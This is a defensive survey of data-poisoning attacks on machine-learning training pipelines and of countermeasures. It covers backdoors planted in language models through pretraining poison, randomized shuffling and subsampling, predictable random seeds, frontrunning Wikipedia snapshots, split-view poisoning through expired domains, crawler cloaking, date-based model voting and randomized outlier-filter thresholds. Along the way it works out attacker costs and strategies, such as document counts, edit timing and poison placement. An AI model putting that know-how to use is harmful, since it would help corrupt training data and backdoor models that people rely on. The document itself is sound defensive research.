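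In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a backdoor that survives shuffling. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the model run a command of the attacker's choosing when a file path contained a certain company's name. The attacker didn't know how the developer would train the model. It assumed only that the poisoned documents would land at random positions, which a private shuffle guarantees.

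With 0.1% poison, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92% of test requests after the first stage of clean training. After two more stages, the figure was 92.7%, compared with 10.5% for a trigger made of rare characters. The clean data taught the model to use tools but never contradicted the poisoned association, which may be why the first backdoor lasted when others didn't.

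The order of the clean fine-tuning stages may matter little. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), reversing those stages barely changed the survival of a backdoor designed to persist.

There is still little evidence on how the timing of poisoned samples within pretraining matters. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) compares poison spread evenly through training with poison that becomes more frequent toward the end. But the even schedule contains 117,629 poisoned samples and the rising one contains 11,723, so any difference in their effects could come from the number of samples instead of their timing.

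### Diluting a fixed number of documents

Shuffling doesn't change how many poisoned documents the model trains on, but a learner with more data than it needs can reduce that number by training on a random subset of its pool. Suppose a backdoor requires the model to train on about 250 poisoned documents, and the learner keeps a random tenth of the pool. The attacker then needs to place about 2,500 poisoned documents in the pool. With exactly 2,500, the learner keeps 250 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, and the attacker falls short about half the time. To have a 95% chance that the learner keeps at least 250, the attacker needs about 2,750.

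An attacker who plants only 250 documents gets about 25 of them into the training set, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attack needs somewhere between 100 and 250 documents in the training set to succeed, so the attacker would have to plant between about 1,000 and 2,500 in the pool.

Discarding data protects the learner here, but adding clean data hardly helps. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results for Llama. It predicts that an attack needs 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas fit about as well, but the results themselves show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on the amount of clean data.

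The protection is limited because the number of documents the attacker must write rises only in proportion to the amount of data the learner discards. A model with 13 billion parameters that trains on 260 billion tokens would need a pool of 2.6 trillion tokens to make the attacker write ten times as many documents. An attacker with 10,000 documents in that pool would still get about 1,000 into the training data. Voting among models also leaves each model with only a fraction of the poison, without discarding any data.

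Repetition may weaken the protection further. If the learner trains ten times on its random tenth of the data, 25 poisoned documents produce 250 exposures. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs made only one pass, so they don't show whether a repeated document counts as much as a new one.

The figure of 250 also applies only to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior, according to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' poisoning rate of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many. However, their attack occasionally succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens.

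General damage to a model's quality depends on the share of poison in the training data, which subsampling leaves unchanged. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with various shares η of corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text than matching models trained only on clean text. This gap grew approximately as a power of η, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. Adding clean data would reduce the damage, because it lowers η.

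### Predictable seeds

Computers usually shuffle with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the generator can compute the whole sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed how popular machine-learning software sets its seeds.

PyTorch and TensorFlow mostly take their random seeds from the operating system's entropy pool, which is sound practice. JAX requires the user to supply a seed so that runs can be reproduced. Keras uses a fixed string as its default seed, so anyone can reproduce its draws unless the user changes it. The version of Keras built into TensorFlow picks a seed between one and a billion, and an attacker with some output to compare against could try them all. Some privacy software takes its seed from the system clock. Even if the clock counts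 microseconds, an attacker who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to check.

A known seed reveals the order of the batches, along with the model's initial parameters and other random choices in training. But a poisoner can use the order only if it also knows the positions of its own examples in the list before the shuffle. A poisoner who publishes web pages usually knows neither these positions nor the length of the list, and the same seed generally produces a different order when the length changes.

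Pythia's developers released enough code and saved states for outsiders to reproduce its pretraining exactly, which let Souly and colleagues restart it at chosen points. Releasing the training order after training did not harm Pythia itself. But if another developer trains a new model on the same data in the same order, that order is already public, so an attacker that can still change some of the data can choose where in training its changes appear.

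Knowing the training order helps an attacker little with a backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues studied, because spreading the poison evenly already works best. It helps much more if the learner stops partway through the list of training documents. An attacker that knows which tenth of the list the learner will use can put all its poison there, and so needs 250 poisoned documents instead of 2,500.

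### Compromised generators

An attacker could also tamper with the random number generator itself. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked randomized smoothing this way. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times to certify how large a change the model's prediction can withstand. They altered a few lines of the generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, so that the noise had a slightly wrong distribution. The certified size of a safe change was then up to 81 times too large.

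Milder versions of the attack were hard to detect. One still exaggerated some certificates 18-fold, but NIST's standard tests for random number generators detected it reliably only when run on more than 100,000 bits at a time. NIST's recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits. Dahiya and colleagues didn't attack shuffling, but they list the reordering attack among the few earlier attacks that exploit randomness in training.

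Statistical tests are even less useful for protecting a private shuffle, because they check whether numbers look random, not whether anyone else knows them. The US National Security Agency once promoted Dual EC, a random number generator with a hidden weakness, which became a standard and the default in a commercial encryption library.

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that finds calls to insecure generators in a program and replaces them while the program runs. It slows training moderately, and considerably more if it also tests the numbers as they are generated. Dahiya and colleagues note that using cryptographic randomness for every number drawn would take too much computation for many machine-learning programs.

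Shuffling needs far fewer random numbers. A random order for a million examples takes about 2.3 megabytes of random bits, so a learner can use a secure generator for the shuffle and keep the fast one for everything else. The learner can also combine several independent sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them.

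## Randomizing when Wikipedia pages are copied

A private shuffle hides when a poisoned document appears in training. A learner can also keep secret when it copies a web page. This matters for pages that an attacker controls only briefly, such as Wikipedia articles, which anyone can edit but volunteers watch for vandalism. If the attacker doesn't know when this will happen, it has to keep a malicious edit in place for longer, and a volunteer may remove the edit before the learner copies the page.

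Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, publishes periodic snapshots of all articles, and developers build training sets from those. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an early and influential language model. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot process copies its page, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it a minute later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, used the term frontrunning for deliberately timing an edit so that it is copied before it is reverted.

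### How predictable the snapshots were

In 2022, each snapshot of English Wikipedia began on a known date, took nearly a day, and copied the pages in a regular order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues used earlier snapshots to predict when the next one would reach each page. Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of when the page was actually copied, and that estimate was uncertain by roughly 30 minutes.

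To find out how long malicious edits last, the researchers searched 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history for the comments that editors leave when they revert a change. The researchers made no edits themselves.

| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits still in place |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 35% |
| 1 hour | 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

From these figures, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to English articles would have reached the snapshot. To keep the estimate conservative, they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest moment the page might have been copied and survived until the latest such moment, and they allowed only one attempt per page. However, they did not account for the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from editing a large share of Wikipedia.

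Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias that Carlini and colleagues studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when their pages will be copied. Models trained on them also rely on them more, because developers have less other text in those languages.

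### A random order over 24 hours

Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the pages in a random order over a longer period. The attacker would still know when the snapshot starts and ends, but not when it reaches any given page.

Suppose the process takes 24 hours and editors remove a malicious edit after 2.5 hours, the average that Carlini and colleagues give for English Wikipedia. The page is equally likely to be copied at any time in the 24 hours, so the snapshot includes the malicious edit with probability 2.5/24, or about 10%. If the process took a week, the probability would fall to 1.5%.

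The 10% that remains isn't comparable to the 6.5% estimated without any defense, because the 6.5% is a lower bound for an attacker with imperfect predictions. An attacker that knew exactly when a page would be copied could edit it a minute earlier and would nearly always succeed. Copying pages in random order prevents this.

The average of 2.5 hours also looks too low. If 10% of reverted edits last more than a day and another 22% last between an hour and a day, the average must be at least 2.6 hours, even if each edit lasted only the minimum for its range. A rough interpolation of the table's figures suggests that an edit made at the start of the 24 hours would be in place for about four of those hours on average. The attacker's chance would then be about 17%.

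An attacker can do even better by restoring its edit after each reversion. Five edits that last 2.5 hours each would cover more than half of the day. Editors would normally block the account or protect the page before then, so the attacker would need several accounts. Carlini and colleagues' figure of 90% assumes that the attacker doesn't have several accounts. Random order also gives no protection to quiet pages where vandalism goes unnoticed for a whole day.

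The copying order is random and private. If it leaks before the snapshot starts, the attacker can time every edit as before. A partial leak also helps the attacker. If the curator (whoever makes the snapshot) published each page as soon as it was copied, an attacker could wait until the last hour and edit only the pages not yet copied. The curator also needs a new order for every snapshot, because an attacker could recover a reused order from published data with the kind of analysis Carlini and colleagues used to work out past copying times.

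### One random moment or many

A curator could instead pick one secret moment at random and copy every page as it stood then. A single edit is equally likely to be copied either way, but the odds that an attack on many pages succeeds are very different. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and an attacker keeps poisoned edits on 1,000 pages for the same 2.5 hours.

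If each page has its own random time, 104 of the edits reach the snapshot, give or take ten, and the attack almost never gets the 250 it needs. If all pages share one random time, all 1,000 edits get in with probability 10%, and otherwise none do. Separate times are safer against this attacker. But an attacker that can edit 3,000 pages would get about 310 edits into the snapshot with separate times, so it would nearly always reach 250, while a shared time would still give it only a 10% chance.

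Wikipedia stores every version of a page along with its date, which allows a variant that Carlini and colleagues don't discuss. The curator could wait until the end of the month, draw a random moment from that month for each page, and export the version that was current then. A leaked draw wouldn't help the attacker, who could no longer change what the page said at that moment. An edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have a 0.35% chance of being selected. The drawback is that the text would be about two weeks old on average.

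### Holding the snapshot for review

The other defense that Carlini and colleagues suggest needs no randomness. The curator copies the pages, holds the copy for a fixed period, applies any corrections that trusted editors make during that time, and then releases it. Even if an attacker knows the whole schedule, its edit still has to escape notice for the full holding period.

According to the table, lengthening the hold from five minutes to one day would reduce the share of malicious edits that survive from 50% to 10%. This is at least as good as copying pages in a random order over the same 24 hours, and it doesn't depend on a secret that could leak. Combining the two adds little, because an edit would have to last between one and two days instead of one, and most edits that survive the first day will probably survive much of the second.

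Only corrections from trusted editors can count, because an attacker could otherwise "correct" good text during the hold and remove it from the snapshot. The curator therefore has to decide whom to trust, which a random order doesn't require. Neither method catches an edit that looks harmless to people but is meant to influence a model.

A one-day holding period may be too short for many wikis. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) measured how long reverted edits had lasted across all the foundation's wikis. Editors had undone 55% of them within 48 hours and 62% within a week, while 13% had lasted more than a year. These figures include every edit after which a page returned to an earlier version, not just vandalism. They also include dictionary projects, on some of which more than 95% of reversions came in a later month than the edit. Still, they are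 a reason to measure reversion times for each wiki before choosing a holding period.

### Current practice at Wikimedia and Common Crawl

Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to Wikimedia, which acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt its snapshots for other reasons. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), it began publishing a new kind of export in January 2026 and dropped the second snapshot of each month. That halves the number of snapshots an attacker can target. The announcement doesn't mention a random order or a holding period.

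The new exports come from a central table of current page versions, which Wikimedia updates every day (Wikimedia Foundation, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The 2022 measurements therefore don't apply to them. The new system doesn't necessarily make frontrunning harder, because if all pages share one daily cutoff, an attacker has only one time to predict. Wikimedia still produces one widely used file of current articles with the old system.

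The Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the SHA-256 checksums that come with each new export. Developers can use these cryptographic hashes of the files to confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published, but the hashes will still match if the published export contains a malicious edit.

A developer could get the protection of a single shared moment, without waiting for Wikimedia to randomize anything, by requesting its snapshot at a secret random time. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, lets customers control when they get snapshots, and a free account includes one a month.

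Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes publicly available copies of web pages, is a larger source of training text. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl prioritizes pages that are central to the web's link network, and it never alters an archive after writing it. The crawler also estimates how quickly each page changes and returns less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). The timing of a visit therefore depends partly on the page's history, which its owner can influence.

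A holding period would be difficult on the wider web because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody reviews changes to the web as a whole, and a legitimate update can replace an entire page. Random timing doesn't require a reviewer, so it could still help with pages that an attacker controls briefly, such as those on a hacked news site or a forum whose moderators delete spam.

### Pages the attacker owns

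Random timing works only if the attacker might lose control of the page before the learner copies it. An attacker who owns a website can leave the poison in place for years, so the learner will collect it no matter when it copies the site.

Attackers can also acquire pages that a dataset already includes. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images itself. Some addresses belong to domains whose owners stopped paying for them, so anyone can buy those domains and replace the images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer sees different images than the makers of the list saw. They found that for $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets they priced.

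To test whether this is enough, they simulated an attack on a copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images on domains that were for sale, without changing any captions. In 60% of cases, the trained model gave the target image the wrong label they had chosen. In a second test, the attack made a filter for explicit content reject a harmless image in 90% of cases. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

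The remedy is again a checksum, this time for each image. The list's makers compute it when they first collect the image, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. The checksum requires no secret and completely blocks changes made after the list was compiled, but it can't help if the image was already poisoned.

Checksums discard a lot of data because they also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. Accepting similar-looking images would keep many of the others, but an attacker can design poisoned images to pass this looser check. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the makers of six datasets published checksums. LAION made them optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model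 than a more secure one.

### Sites that recognize the crawler

A website can also serve crawlers different content from what it shows people. Randomizing the crawl time doesn't prevent this, because the operator can choose what to serve after the request arrives, when the time is no longer private. A review period doesn't help either if reviewers see only the clean version.

Some site owners already do this to defend against unwanted copying. Sullivan (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Venom*, presented a toolkit that identifies crawlers by their request headers, behavior and known network addresses, and then alters what the site sends them. The talk included a study in which language models trained on such content performed worse. Sullivan aims to make unauthorized crawling unprofitable, but acknowledges that the method raises legal and ethical dilemmas. A poisoner with a website could use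 the same technique to plant a backdoor.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced a milder tool called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. It leads crawlers that ignore a site's no-crawl instructions through linked AI-generated pages that human visitors don't see. Cloudflare said the pages would contain true but irrelevant facts, to avoid spreading misinformation. The pages waste the crawler's time and help Cloudflare identify it, but a learner that keeps them still trains on text that no person was meant to read.

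### What a disguise would cost

A developer could avoid special treatment by making its crawler look like an ordinary visitor, but site owners would then lose most of the control they now have. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself as CCBot, and site owners can verify that a request comes from it, according to Known Agents' *What is CCBot?*. They can therefore see what it copies, complain if it causes problems, or refuse it by name in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may visit.

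Many site owners do refuse crawling. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that about 492,000 sites name CCBot in robots.txt, and that about 95% of these mentions block it. Some of these blocks are default settings the owner never considered. Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. But a developer can't tell from outside which blocks were deliberate, and a disguised crawler that ignored them all would override hundreds of thousands of owners.

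Disguising a crawler is also risky because the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page warns that Wikimedia may block clients that don't identify themselves properly. As more crawlers pose as people, sites have more reason to put obstacles in the way of real visitors.

A less drastic option is for the developer to collect pages with a crawler that identifies itself, then revisit a small random sample as an ordinary visitor and compare the two versions. If a site serves poison to the crawler on 250 pages and the developer rechecks 1% of all pages, the chance that it rechecks at least one of the 250 is 92%. The developer could announce that it makes such checks, respect every refusal addressed to its named crawler, and keep only the choice of pages and times private.

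This would still involve some undeclared visits, and it works only if the site can't recognize them. Many pages also differ between visits for innocent reasons, such as updated news or personalized ads, so a mismatch would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove an attack.

### How early an attack starts and how long it lasts

These defenses all try to keep poison out of the data, but a learner can also use dates to limit the damage from poison that gets in. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose measuring an attack by time instead of by the corruption budget η, because an attacker can often write more poisoned examples easily but can't publish them in the past.

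They measure an attack by its earliness, which is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration, which is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. With monthly data that ends in December, an attack that ran from August to October has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples during that time. The only restriction is that it can't falsify the date on which an example became available.

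Their defense is a vote among models, like the partition method described earlier, but it groups the data by date instead of by a hash. Each month, the learner trains one new model on recent data, and the latest models vote. Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on a single month of data, and 18 assign a headline to "politics" and 6 to "travel". An attack that lasted five months can change at most five votes, so "politics" still wins by at least 13 to 11, however many examples the attacker planted.

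If each model trained on three months of data instead, their training periods would overlap, and a five-month attack would reach seven models, enough to reverse the result. As with other partition votes, the guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. A vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. The vote was provably safe for a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

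Having more models in the vote gives more protection, but the oldest ones are less accurate on current events. News went out of date quickly in the test data, where a model trained on the latest month recognized 59% of world news headlines and one trained on the latest twelve months combined recognized only 26%. For travel headlines, the longer period was better, at 62% compared with 52%. Voting requires little extra training, because a learner that updates its model every month can keep the old ones. As in other votes, though, every model has to process each request.

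This kind of vote works well against frontrunning. If each model trains only on text that first appeared in one month's snapshot, a burst of edits just before a snapshot reaches only one model, no matter how many pages the edits change.

Split-view poisoning is harder to defend against because the new owner of a domain serves new images from an old address. If the learner takes the date from the original list, the poison appears to be years old and can reach every model. The learner has to date each image from when it first saw that exact content, using a saved checksum. A recently purchased domain then affects only recent models. But the method can't stop an attacker who has published poison on their own site every month for two years, because by then all 24 models have trained on some of it.

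## Choosing the outlier-filter threshold at random

An outlier filter removes examples whose content differs too much from the rest, whereas voting by date ignores content. The learner has to set a threshold for how much difference to allow, and it can choose that threshold at random.

Most of these filters are distance-based. The learner turns each example into a list of numbers, such as the count of each word in an email, and averages the examples in each class to find the class's center. It then removes every example farther than some threshold from its class's center. A stricter threshold removes more poison but also more unusual clean examples.

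An attacker who knows the threshold can place poisoned points just inside it. If the filter removes everything more than 10 units from the center, a poisoned point at 9.9 units always gets through, and it usually does more damage than one closer to the center.

### Filters with a known threshold

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) bounded the damage any attacker could do to a learner with such a filter. Their attacker sees the clean data and adds examples to it. For each model, they add the average loss on the clean data to η times the largest loss that a single permitted example could cause (η here is relative to the number of clean examples). A learner that minimizes its total loss can't end up with a loss above any model's sum, so the lowest sum is an upper bound for every attack.

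Their algorithm finds this model by repeatedly picking the worst permitted example for the current model and adjusting the model to it. The examples it picks also form an attack. On images of the digits 1 and 7, this attack put nearly all its poison around a single point on the filter's boundary.

They combined the distance filter with a "slab" filter, which measures distance only along the line between the two class centers. When the learner knew the true centers, no attack they tried on the digits raised the error above 4%, even with 30% added poison, and the certified limit was 7%. On movie reviews from IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many ways to create poison that passes the filter.

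A real learner has to estimate the centers from poisoned data. With 30% poison, the attacker could move the centers, which rotated the slab and let in examples that the original filter would have removed. The error on the digits rose to 40%.

In a follow-up, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks that evade five kinds of filter at once. The filters included the distance and slab filters and one that removes examples far from their nearest neighbors. Poisoned examples evade that last filter by being close together. Grouping the poison this way doesn't weaken the attack on common two-class models, because copies of two examples, one per class, can do as much damage as any more varied set. With each filter set to remove 5% of the data, adding 3% poison (about 124 emails) raised the error of an email spam classifier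 from 3% to 24%.

A secret random choice among these five filters would not have helped, since the same poison gets past all of them. But Koh and colleagues also found that the attacks did much less damage when the attacker was wrong about how the learner trained its model and the learner removed examples the model fit poorly. They advise an uncertain attacker to aim for a stricter threshold than it expects, which makes the poison less likely to be filtered out but usually weaker. A random threshold is meant to force the attacker into this choice.

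*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) described the distance and slab filters as not viable, but they remain in use as a reference point. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) lists removing examples far from class centers among the standard defenses, and notes that defenses usually only lessen the damage and also reduce accuracy somewhat.

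### The threshold game

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the choice of threshold as a game. The attacker decides how far from the center to put each poisoned example, and the learner picks a threshold θ without knowing the attacker's choice. The learner's loss is

(harm from all poison within θ) + (cost of the clean data removed at θ).

The attacker gains whatever the learner loses. Poison does more harm the farther out it is, and a smaller filter threshold θ removes more clean data.

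Suppose there are only two thresholds. Poison just inside the strict one does 2 units of harm, and poison just inside the loose one does 6. The strict filter also does the learner 3 units of harm by removing clean data, while the loose filter does no such harm.

| Learner's loss | Poison inside the strict threshold | Poison just inside the loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
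| Always loose | 2 + 0 = 2 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Loose one time in three | 4 | 4 |

If the learner always uses the strict filter, the attacker puts its poison inside that filter's threshold, and the learner loses 5. The learner would do better with the loose filter, which lets in the same poison and removes no clean data. But once it switches, the attacker moves its poison outward and the loss rises to 6, so the learner does better to switch back. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, and here no pair of fixed choices has this property.

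If the learner secretly uses the loose filter one time in three, it loses 4 on average whether the poison is near the strict threshold or the loose one. Poison near the loose threshold does three times as much harm when it gets through, but it gets through only a third of the time.

Ou and Samavi prove that an equilibrium needs this kind of balance for any number of thresholds. For every threshold r that the learner sometimes uses,

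(probability that θ is at least r) × (harm of poison at r)

must be the same. If poison at one threshold paid less than elsewhere, the attacker would put none there, and the learner could loosen that threshold for free.

Using more thresholds can lower the loss further. Suppose the learner also has a medium filter that admits 3 units of harm and adds 1 unit of loss by discarding clean data. Using each of the three filters a third of the time satisfies the condition, since 1 × 2, ⅔ × 3 and ⅓ × 6 all equal 2. Discarding clean data adds 4/3 on average, so the total loss is about 3.3, compared with 4 for the medium filter alone.

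### When a fixed threshold is best

Ou and Samavi's first proposition is that an equilibrium with a fixed threshold is "very unlikely to exist", but they don't define a probability that would make this a mathematical statement. In his master's thesis, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack* (2020), Ou replaced it with the condition that a fixed threshold can be an equilibrium only if poison stops benefiting the attacker at the same distance at which stricter filtering stops benefiting the defender.

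The example with two thresholds suggests that this is less of a coincidence than it sounds. Let the strict filter admit harm a and cost c, and let the loose one admit harm b and cost nothing. The best mixture uses the loose filter with probability a/b, and the learner then loses

a + c(1 − a/b),

which is ca/b less than with the strict filter alone. If the strict filter stops all harm, a is zero and randomizing saves nothing. It also saves nothing if c is at least b, because the learner should then never use the strict filter. The proof in both works overlooks this second case, in which the attacker puts its poison as far out as possible and the learner still prefers not to filter.

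Both cases are plausible. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) gives conditions under which a tight enough threshold around trusted centers stops any number of poisoned examples from producing the model the attacker wants. Ou's calculations also gave a fixed threshold as the best choice in several experiments. One experiment used a filter that removed examples on which a model trained on trusted data had a high loss. At the chosen threshold, attacks had almost no effect, and the filter removed only 9% of genuine emails and 0.6% of genuine digits.

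### Gains of about one percentage point

Ou and Samavi tested random thresholds on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data. With two thresholds, the trained model classified 85.6% of test emails correctly, and with three it classified 86.1% correctly. The paper shows the results for fixed thresholds only in a graph, but Ou's thesis gives 84.8% for the best one. The difference between three random thresholds and the best fixed one is 1.3 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,381 test emails.

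The thesis adds a principal-component filter that is stricter in directions where clean data vary little. It also tests both filters on the digits 1 and 7. In some experiments, the learner started with a trusted dataset and filtered only data that arrived later. In these experiments, Ou subtracted 0.2 points from the accuracy for every 1% of genuine data removed.

| Filter and data | Best fixed threshold | Random threshold |
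|---|---|---|
| Distance, emails | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| Principal components, emails | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Distance, emails, trusted start | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Distance, digits, trusted start | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| Principal components, emails, trusted start | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Principal components, digits, trusted start | 95.5% | 96.0% |

Even these small gains are doubtful. The best fixed filters in the thesis all remove exactly 0%, 10% or 20% of the data, while the random ones could remove any percentage. In the last row, the random thresholds removed between 1.3% and 3.4%, so a fixed filter at 2.5% might have done just as well. In the fourth and fifth rows, the scores don't match the accuracies and removal rates that Ou reports. Recomputing the scores from those figures would put the fixed threshold ahead in both rows, although a misprint could explain the mismatch.

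The mixtures may not be equilibria either. In the first experiment, the learner with two thresholds removed 5.8% of the data about half the time and 15.7% otherwise. The balance condition then requires poison at the 5.8% threshold to do about twice the harm of poison at 15.7%. The learner with three thresholds removed 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3%, each a third of the time, which implies that poison at 5.8% does three times the harm of poison at 16.3%. Both mixtures can be equilibria only if removing another 0.6% of the data cuts the harm by a third.

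Ou and Samavi acknowledge that they estimated the harm from poisoning and from filtering in experiments with fixed thresholds. They also assume that the attacker can't move the centers much. Steinhardt and colleagues' attacker moved them a lot with 30% poison, not far above the 20% in Ou and Samavi's experiments.

### Poison inside the strictest threshold

A random threshold doesn't stop poison that is inside the strictest threshold the learner might draw. Ou and Samavi note that placing all the poison there is one of the attacker's best strategies. In the two-threshold example, this poison does 2 units of harm with either filter. The learner gains only on clean data, where it loses 2 units on average instead of 3.

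The thesis has a similar pattern. In three of the four experiments with a trusted start, the random threshold gave a less accurate model than the best fixed one, and scored higher only because it removed less genuine data. For the distance filter on emails, the random threshold lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 82.7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine emails removed from 8.7% to 0.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty Ou set for lost data.

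The attacker can still adapt to the clean data when the threshold is secret. It can read that data and find the most damaging position inside the strictest possible threshold, knowing that its poison and all the clean data in that region will reach the model. The secret threshold hides only whether examples farther out are kept, whereas a secret subsample would hide which clean examples inside the region the learner uses.

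Steinhardt and colleagues caution against relying on secrecy. A freshly drawn threshold is more like a secret key than a secret method, but it is easy to guess. In the example, an attacker that guesses the strict filter is right two times in three. The learner is protected because the attacker loses a lot when it guesses wrong.

If the draw leaks before the attacker acts, the learner loses 5 if it drew the strict filter and 6 if it drew the loose one. It loses about 5.3 on average, which is worse than the 5 it would lose by always being strict. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which studies where to place monitors in a network, states the general rule that when the attacker sees the draw, the result is an average of the results for fixed choices, so it can't beat the best of them. The damage is mild compared with that from a leaked subsample, which can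 give the attacker the whole training set. In this example, randomizing is worthwhile unless the chance of a leak is above 75%.

Classifiers that choose at random among several models have the same weakness against attackers who alter an input after training. An altered input that fools every model always works. Those attackers can often retry until the classifier picks a model they can fool, whereas a poisoner usually has to wait for the learner to train again.

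### Spreading the poison, weighting the data

Ou and Samavi assume that neither side sees the other's move, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes classical data poisoning as a game in which the attacker commits to its data first and the learner then trains on it. A learner that moves second might notice a suspicious cluster of examples at one distance and set its threshold just below that distance.

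The attacker can avoid this by placing half its poison inside the strict threshold and half near the loose one. The strict filter then admits 1 unit of harm from the first half and causes 3 more itself, while the loose filter admits 1 unit from the first half and 3 from the second. The learner loses 4 units with either filter, even if it knows exactly where the poison is.

The learner could use a similar method, though neither Ou nor Samavi discusses it. It could always keep the examples between the two thresholds but give them a third of the normal weight in training, instead of removing them two times in three. Poison near the loose threshold would then do 6/3 = 2 units of harm, and the reduced weight of clean data would do another 2. The total is again 4, but the learner has no secret that could leak, much like the targeted-poisoning learners that can publish their random number.

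This works only if harm is proportional to weight, as it is in the threshold game, which adds up the harm of separate examples. Real models may behave differently. In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, the model started to fit the poison once there was enough of it, so a third of the weight might cause much less than a third of the harm, or nearly all of it.

### Filtering in rounds

The value of 4 is an average. In a single training run, the learner may draw the loose filter when the poison is near that filter's threshold, and lose 6. Ou therefore considers the game most useful for learners that retrain regularly and care about their average loss.

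A learner that chooses its threshold at random should draw a new one each round. If it keeps its first draw and the attacker learns that threshold, the average loss in every later round is about 5.3 instead of 4.

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, study repeated rounds without secret draws. The attacker knows the previous round's threshold, and the learner implicitly offers to keep the filter lenient as long as the poison stays mild. Under the "Tit-for-tat" rule, the learner becomes permanently strict once data quality falls too far. Under "Elastic", it adjusts each threshold in proportion to the poison's position in the previous round.

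The bargain holds only if the learner is likely to notice violations. If the learner never notices them, the attacker has no reason to cooperate. Suppose the attacker values each round at 90% of the one before, and the learner misses half of all violations. By Fu and colleagues' formula, the attacker keeps to the bargain if doing so earns at least 18% of what a violation would.

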